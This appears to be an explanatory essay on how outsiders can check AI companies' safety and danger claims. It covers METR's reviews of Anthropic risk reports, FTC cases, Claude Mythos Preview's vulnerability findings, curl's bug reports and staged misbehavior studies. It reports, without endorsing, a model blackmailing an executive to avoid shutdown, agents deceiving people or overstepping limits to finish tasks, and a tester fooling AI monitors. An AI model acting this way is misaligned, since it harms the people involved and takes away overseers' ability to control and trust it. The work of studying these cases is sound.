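According to an older theory, claimants will provide evidence even if no one checks up on them. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure traces it to papers that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose that developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then has a reason to publish its score. The average among the silent falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the developer with the lowest score has no reason to publish. Customers can therefore assume that a silent developer has the lowest score. By the same logic, they should give no credit to a claim without evidence if the evidence would have been free to provide.

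The argument weakens if proof costs money. If each point is worth $20,000 in sales and proof costs $400,000, as the vendor's tests did, proof pays only when it raises a developer's perceived score by more than 20 points. Developers with scores below 40 therefore stay silent, and customers assume each has the group's average score of 20. Customers can no longer infer from silence that a product is among the very worst, because a developer with a score of 39 looks the same as one with a score of 0.

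Audiences also have to be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers guessed too favorably about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted this well, and those who expected more trust withheld more. Customers for AI products may get little such feedback, since a badly tested product can work for years before it causes the harm that better tests would have predicted.

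If developers can't prove quality at all, careful ones may leave the market. George Akerlof described this in 1970 with used cars, where buyers can't tell a good car from a "lemon". Suppose customers would pay $1 million for a well-tested AI product and $400,000 for an untested one, and believe half of the products are well tested. They will offer $700,000 for any product. A careful vendor with costs of $800,000 leaves the market, and the price falls to $400,000.

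*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on Akerlof's idea. Participants could hand decisions to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them lemons. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants with complete information avoided the lemons but still gave only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so they earned about 20% less than they could have.

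The theory of disclosure also assumes that everyone knows the developer has something to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers laboratories that may or may not have found verifiable evidence of danger in their own systems. Publishing the evidence helps outsiders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. It also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, which may lead the rival to speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable lead lose the most from this, so they withhold the evidence more often. Ding opens with Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the warning "fear-based marketing".

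In Ding's worked example, which uses invented values, a fifth of projects find evidence of danger. Among laboratories with such evidence, 18% of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28% of the others. These figures imply that about one in six silent projects is hiding evidence of danger, so an outsider can't tell from a project's silence whether it found any. Larger rewards for publishing lead to more warnings but also make rivals more likely to speed up. A large enough reward makes the risk of an accident higher than if nobody could publish warnings. Adding a confidential way to warn defenders works better in the example. The chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and laboratories report more of the dangers they find.

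## Checking companies' claims that their systems are safe

Some developers publish long reports to back their safety claims, and readers must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good case to study because the claim was one sentence long, the section arguing for it was five pages, and Anthropic cooperated with the reviewers.

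### One claim about automated research

In that section Anthropic considered AI that could do research and development (R&D) by itself. Very fast progress might upset the balance of power between countries, and models with dangerous goals might use new technology against people. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, that AI research was a reasonable early proxy for research in other fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore "very low".

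Anthropic's own tests gave limited support to the first step. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on another set would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them saw more than a 50% chance that better software around the model could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

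To check this, METR received the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, some results from internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and an internal review of the report. From its earlier review of the sabotage report, it also had five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers could discuss the new material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

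In this correspondence METR learned that Anthropic had miscounted. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". It contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

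The answer options were a bigger problem than the one missing answer. The lowest probability that participants could choose was "<50%". All 16 could have put the chance at 40%, which isn't very low, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. Surveying more people wouldn't have fixed this. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had answered no, Anthropic could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 17% of its staff would answer yes. That limits the share of staff who think the model is probably good enough, but not the probability that it is. METR rated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one. It suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

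The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included "ASL-4", one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which call for stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up selectively with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

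METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its experience of running controlled trials with programmers. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in the same way, the survey overstated what Opus 4.6 could do, so it isn't clear whether the survey's errors overall made the model look more or less capable than it was.

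METR's other two significant objections were about the argument, so no survey could have met them. The first was that AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could speed up progress enough to bring on the dangers Anthropic had described. The survey contained some evidence of a speed-up, since staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The second objection was that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated, say, research on biological weapons. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in several fields. It didn't investigate the question deeply because it lacked the relevant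 expertise.

METR listed nine issues in the original report, five significant and four minor. It rated none "critical", its label for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. Without outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough. Part of that outside evidence came from months of public use, which isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

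METR expected Anthropic to respond by clarifying that a participant hadn't answered the question and by adding the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements, to match the survey. METR wrote an updated review that dropped these two issues and kept the other seven. The two corrections would take a few words, whereas most of the remaining issues required a new survey, other data or a better argument. METR published both versions on May 8 and recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers could easily have overlooked the miscount. METR (2026) had also written two versions of its March review of the sabotage report.

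Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review or redacted sensitive information from it, but did neither. The review's appendix gives dates for each stage but no staff hours, so we don't know how much work it took to check those five pages.

### From "very low" to "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026, tests of what models could do were even less useful for ruling out automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the new report, Anthropic's best task-based tests had *saturated*: models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure their improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. The argument had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up, which was one of METR's objections in the spring.

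Anthropic stated publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's own measurement couldn't settle whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of two. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index also measures something slightly different from Anthropic's claim, because models can improve faster for reasons other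 than AI's help with research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After about half a person-year of work, with far more access than most outsiders get, METR could neither verify nor refute "not yet by a factor of 2", because the claim was more precise than the evidence allowed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, came out of the same work. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Such a threshold is supposed to give warning before the risk is high, so a developer can be right that the risk is low and still be late to recognize that a model has crossed the threshold.

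### Claims about misalignment

METR's October 2026 review addressed the harder question of whether misalignment in Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk "low" as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this rating was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

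The grounds for agreement matter because Anthropic had offered several. It argued that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes of some kinds of misalignment. If all of these were well supported, the conclusion might still hold despite a mistake about one. But if it depends mostly on the models' limits, it has to be established again for every stronger model. Anthropic acknowledged in its list of limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that covert capabilities might already be stronger than it believed.

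Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the spring, the unpublished evidence had mostly had the opposite effect, because what Anthropic told METR in correspondence made the risk from automated research look lower. So a reader who knows only that a company has withheld something can't tell whether it would support or weaken the company's claim.

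Reviews like these depend on what the company chooses to supply. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods wouldn't have held up against a developer trying to game the review. Reviewers don't have to trust the company as much when they attack a safeguard directly. METR says that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

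Companies also make claims about misalignment outside their risk reports, with less evidence. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei accepted the company could have handled this better.

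### What model cards let a reader check

METR could ask for the survey questions, but most readers have only the published model card. Several studies have examined how much of a company's safety claims readers can check from the card alone.

In his 2025 article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on tests for dangerous capabilities. Models often did well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why the results still meant the models were safe. He also thought the companies hadn't tried hard enough to draw out what their models could do, and hadn't published enough for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. This was one critic's judgment of three companies, but Anthropic's February report fits the pattern.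 The model passed the 0.6 mark on a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability, and the company then relied on other evidence.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies with a simpler test, scoring them on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts about their data, computing, models, and how people use those models. Ten developers averaged 37 points in 2023, and 14 averaged 58 in 2024. In 2025 the average for 13 companies was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney both at 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall from 58 to 40 doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive.

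A high score on the index shows that a company discloses a lot, which makes checking possible. It doesn't show that the company's safety claims are true, or even that it disclosed the facts a checker would need. A developer could earn points for describing its training data and still not explain why a worrying test result is acceptable.

STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, is aimed more directly at this gap. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer should explain what threat a test represents, how it built and graded the test, how it tried to get the model's best performance, how people do on the same questions, and how it drew its conclusion from the results. These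 details affect how a score should be interpreted. For example, a model's score of 60% on questions about laboratory work may be reassuring if experts average 90% but alarming if they average 40%.

Reporting was still patchy in 2026. Stanford's AI Index for that year found that the leading laboratories consistently report results on capability benchmarks but not on most safety benchmarks. Kaur's review of public disclosures showed that the published numbers are often incomplete.

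Better reporting would make these documents easier to check, but it wouldn't settle every question about them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when it comes to losing control of AI. Companies don't make structured, standardized claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A model card could report such a score in full detail without showing how the model would behave elsewhere. Cotra recommends publishing more of the underlying evidence because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards from private judgments.

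### Accuracy claims by vendors

Claims about finished products can be far easier to test. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing, although it marketed the tool to people checking all sorts of online content.

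Refuting Workado's 98% claim would have taken very little work. A tester needs only about 20 ordinary texts whose authorship is known. Three or more mistakes would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the tool were 98% accurate, but would be almost certain if it were 53% accurate. Measuring the true accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 400 texts. Workado's claim was easy to test because it contained a number, anyone could buy the product, and each answer was plainly right or wrong. METR had no such quick test for the claim of "very low".

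Getting the claim withdrawn took longer than testing it. According to the FTC, the commission proposed an order, invited public comments, and responded to the two it received before approving the final version. The order requires Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado may still advertise 98% accuracy if it has such evidence.

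The agency had brought two related cases in late 2024. One was against IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for the claim about bias, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. A customer could have tested for bias with a large and varied set of photographs, but only the company knew what was in its training data.

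Evolv sold AI-based scanners to schools and other venues, advertising that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that this was deceptive, citing a seven-inch knife that the scanners missed and someone then used to stab a student. A school can test a scanner by carrying knives through it, and should vary the knives' sizes and hiding places. It also has to count false alarms, because a scanner could catch every knife by flagging everyone.

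All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The three cases also can't show how common false accuracy claims are, since regulators tend to pursue cases they expect to win.

### What companies say in reply

Developers have reasons for not publishing everything. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The first reason is hard to dispute in some cases. For example, a list of the requests that get past a developer's biological-weapons filter would help outsiders judge how good the filter is, but it would also show attackers how to beat it. Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.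 The public still had to rely on the reviewers' word, but Anthropic was no longer the only judge of its redactions.

Anthropic made its redactions in the autumn 2026 assessment because the material could help other developers, a reason that is harder for outsiders to judge. Someone who thinks that AI is advancing dangerously fast may welcome the redactions, but they also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine them. Publishing the evidence might not have settled anything, but it would have let other experts try to interpret it.

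Companies can also object, with some justification, that openness attracts criticism that silent competitors avoid. METR's list of publications up to November 5, 2026 includes five reviews of a company's risk report, and all five are about Anthropic. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the August report, has separate headings for three lapses he could not have written about if the company had published nothing: an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, training directly on misaligned behavior, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading.

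Amodei made a broader version of this argument in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed Anthropic decisions that he considered bad for safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had taken that helped safety at a commercial cost, including its extensive reports and model cards. Amodei also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. Mowshowitz agreed that the steps had come at substantial cost, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

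The objection is a good reason not to rank companies by how many faults reviewers have found. METR found nine issues in five pages, but it would have had none to list in a one-line assurance that a model was safe. The objection is a weaker reason for publishing less, because critics can also count missing evidence as a fault, as the Transparency Index does when it gives a score of zero to a company that discloses nothing.

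## Checking claims that an AI system is dangerous

Developers also claim that their own models are dangerous. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find *vulnerabilities*, flaws an attacker can use, in some of the world's most important software. The model could also write *exploits*, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave selected companies and software maintainers access so that they could repair their systems first. Some skeptics dismissed the warning as marketing, since calling a model dangerous also makes it sound impressive.

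### From the tests to the headline

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind Anthropic's claim. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test its ideas. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

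One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Quoting the $50 without the number of attempts makes the search sound about 400 times cheaper than it was.

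The comparison with older models also depends on the setup. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. This was a large improvement, but Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. The exploits also ran in a JavaScript shell, which runs scripts without the rest of the browser and its defenses.

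In a broader test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Someone could accurately report this as something no earlier Claude model in the test had done, or as a success rate of about 0.14%.

In the most widely repeated claim, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major browser and operating system. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in the headline *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'*. (A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's developers don't yet know about.) In the more cautious technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and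 agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. If this held for the remaining findings, they wrote, they would have over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The headline mentioned neither this condition nor the number of reports reviewed. The 198 reports also weren't a random sample of the model's findings, because Anthropic sent contractors the bugs it rated most severe.

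Outsiders couldn't check most of the findings in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the hidden reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainers. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the report in April and hasn't changed it since, but not that the flaw is real. The researchers acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify.

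Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that, by November 2, its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Software maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to them. These totals make the April claim much more believable, but they include flaws of every severity and the work of several Claude models, and the firms that confirmed them were working for Anthropic. Human review was the slowest step, as the models had produced candidates about six times as fast as the firms could review them.

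### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities because the evidence for a jump was much stronger for one than for the other.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index of exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in writing exploits. Its review wasn't wholly independent of Anthropic, which had made the claim and had also created one of the four tests that contributed most to the result. The other three came from elsewhere, including the UK AI Security Institute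 (AISI).

The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. They had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models, because both scored near the maximum.

AISI had run its own tests of the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts leave its success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. ARY News' *Anthropic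 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* later quoted AISI as reporting six successes in ten for a newer version. That increase could easily be due to chance, though the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

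The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI knew of no test of this ability that was still hard enough to measure improvement, so it counted the severe vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and more searching would probably have found more flaws even with an older model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had caught in an earlier version. This comparison would also reveal little about which model was better if Mozilla spent ten times as much on the search.

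The evidence lacked a comparison at equal cost, in which both models would get the same code and budget, and reviewers would check the findings without knowing which model produced them. Without one, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both would reduce the time people need to check its reports.

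### How the rebuttals spread

Dismissing a warning can take as little effort as issuing one. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted someone who had not yet read all the write-ups but thought the announcement "smells overhyped". This person also objected that outsiders couldn't test the model and that the role of humans in its discoveries was unclear. Those were good reasons to withhold judgment in April, but they weren't evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated.

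The most influential rebuttal came from AISLE, a startup whose own AI system searches for vulnerabilities. It gave small, cheap models some of the code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws, and reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* states that the models didn't have to search a whole program on their own, because AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the skeptics' arguments, the models also received hints. The essay names several prominent people who cited the result, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the writer Cal Newport.

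Giving a model only the flawed code removes most of the work of finding the flaw. Suppose a program has 5,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function but also one in ten sound ones. The model gets a perfect score if it is tested only on the flawed function. If it has to search the whole program, it also raises about 500 false alarms, and someone has to check them all along with the real finding.

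The title of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* was much more confident than its evidence justified. The article reported mixed results on the OpenBSD flaw. One small model reconstructed the whole attack, while another labeled the code safe. Vidoc, another group that tried to reproduce the finding, succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6 in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 missed the flaw every time.

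AISLE had better evidence than the small-model experiment. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, AISLE's Stanislav Fort pointed out that the company's full system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested programs. This supports the claim that other AI tools were already good at finding vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that a small model could have done what Mythos Preview did.

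Corrections often arrive after people have formed an opinion. Epoch's review came out 65 days after Anthropic's announcement, while podcast host Rob Wiblin had released an explainer video within days. Wiblin later responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

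Most measurements of how far corrections spread come from other subjects. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But they compared different stories, not claims with their corrections. *Hoaxy* (Shao and colleagues, 2016) covers corrections more directly and found that people typically shared fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the misinformation. Neither study covers technical claims like those about Mythos Preview, which take much longer to check than a typical rumor.

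### Vulnerability reports to curl

Every vulnerability report is a small claim that a piece of software is dangerous, and the software's maintainers have to check it. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer tool used on billions of devices, has published unusually good figures on this work.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. The true figure was probably nearer the low end, since few reports took three hours. Still, some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

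About 20% of the reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop". Another 75% or so were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor obviously written by AI, though he suspected AI in many. People who sent bad reports risked little. The platform could lower their reputation score or ban them, but they could open a new account. A genuine report could earn a bounty, which had averaged about $1,100 since 2019.

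The project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, but the slop had practically disappeared, and 15% to 16% of reports identified genuine vulnerabilities. Losing the reward may have discouraged careless reporters. AI tools had also improved, and the project had moved to another reporting platform and back, so its figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

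The work remained unmanageable even as the reports improved, because the team now had to take most of them seriously. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. From October 26, they asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping others would help check them. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) and his other posts from that autumn describe hundreds of recent reports, all written or researched with some help from AI.

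In 2025, a reader of Stenberg's blog advised him to stop reading and close any report that showed the telltale signs of ChatGPT. This would have saved a great deal of time that year, but a year later it would have meant rejecting nearly every genuine vulnerability that people reported.

### A doubted warning

In May 2026 Stenberg received a report from someone who had used Mythos Preview to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the curl team had determined that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

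That was a reasonable reading of one scan, and Stenberg noted that the model might do better on other software. But the comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. A fair test would have given every tool the same version of the code from before those fixes.

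The Mythos Preview scan also missed some flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that in June the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities that people had found after the scan, including one that was 25 years old. A scan that finds few flaws is therefore poor evidence either that few remain or that the tool is no better than others.

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, which she had found with the company's new scanning service. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated "high".

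The discovery confirmed Anthropic's broader warning that AI could find serious flaws even in heavily tested software. It didn't prove that Stenberg had misjudged Mythos Preview in May, because he didn't know which model the service used. An attack using the flaw would work only if many conditions held at once, and Stenberg thought an attempt would most likely just crash the program.

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

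A skeptic could report that only 11% of Anthropic's claims in this batch held up, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 94% for the findings that outside firms had reviewed. Much of the gap may come from what each side counts. The 94% includes real flaws that a maintainer may decide not to fix, for example because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach. The curl team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. If ordinary bugs count too, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem.

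### Staged demonstrations of misbehavior

Other danger claims concern what a model might choose to do. Real examples of serious misbehavior are rare, so researchers often build scenarios meant to elicit it. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, a model managing email at a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

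People who repeat only the 96% leave out most of the setup. The researchers had deliberately given the model few other ways to reach its goal, and reported that they hadn't seen such behavior in real use. In a variation, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

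*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had credited the animals with more understanding than the evidence supported. Herbert Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee named Nim would learn to form sentences. When he reviewed videotapes of Nim, he found that many of the signs imitated ones the teachers had just made. The paper argued that scheming research had similar weaknesses: it relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models in terms that implied human motives.

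Researchers who stage such scenarios defend them as a way to discover dangerous behavior before anyone gives a model the power to do real harm. The Anthropic team had presented its experiment this way and listed the artificial setup among its limitations. One blackmail attempt shows that a model can behave this way in some situation. But showing what caused the behavior requires a control condition, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown, and showing how common it is requires a sample of ordinary use. The defense therefore holds for a narrow claim about what is possible, but is much weaker for the headline that AI blackmails people to survive.

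METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because it needed to know how AI agents were behaving inside companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it drew on real incidents from public documents and private company reports, and on cases where models had cheated in its own tests. It also considered some artificial evidence, including the companies' red-teaming and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given flaws.

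The real incidents pointed to a different danger from the one in the blackmail scenario. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. It knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power.

A short summary of a demonstration can omit a lot, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring shows. A METR researcher spent three weeks on the test and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". But the researcher was playing the part of the AI, and nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes. METR judged that monitors with access to those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did.

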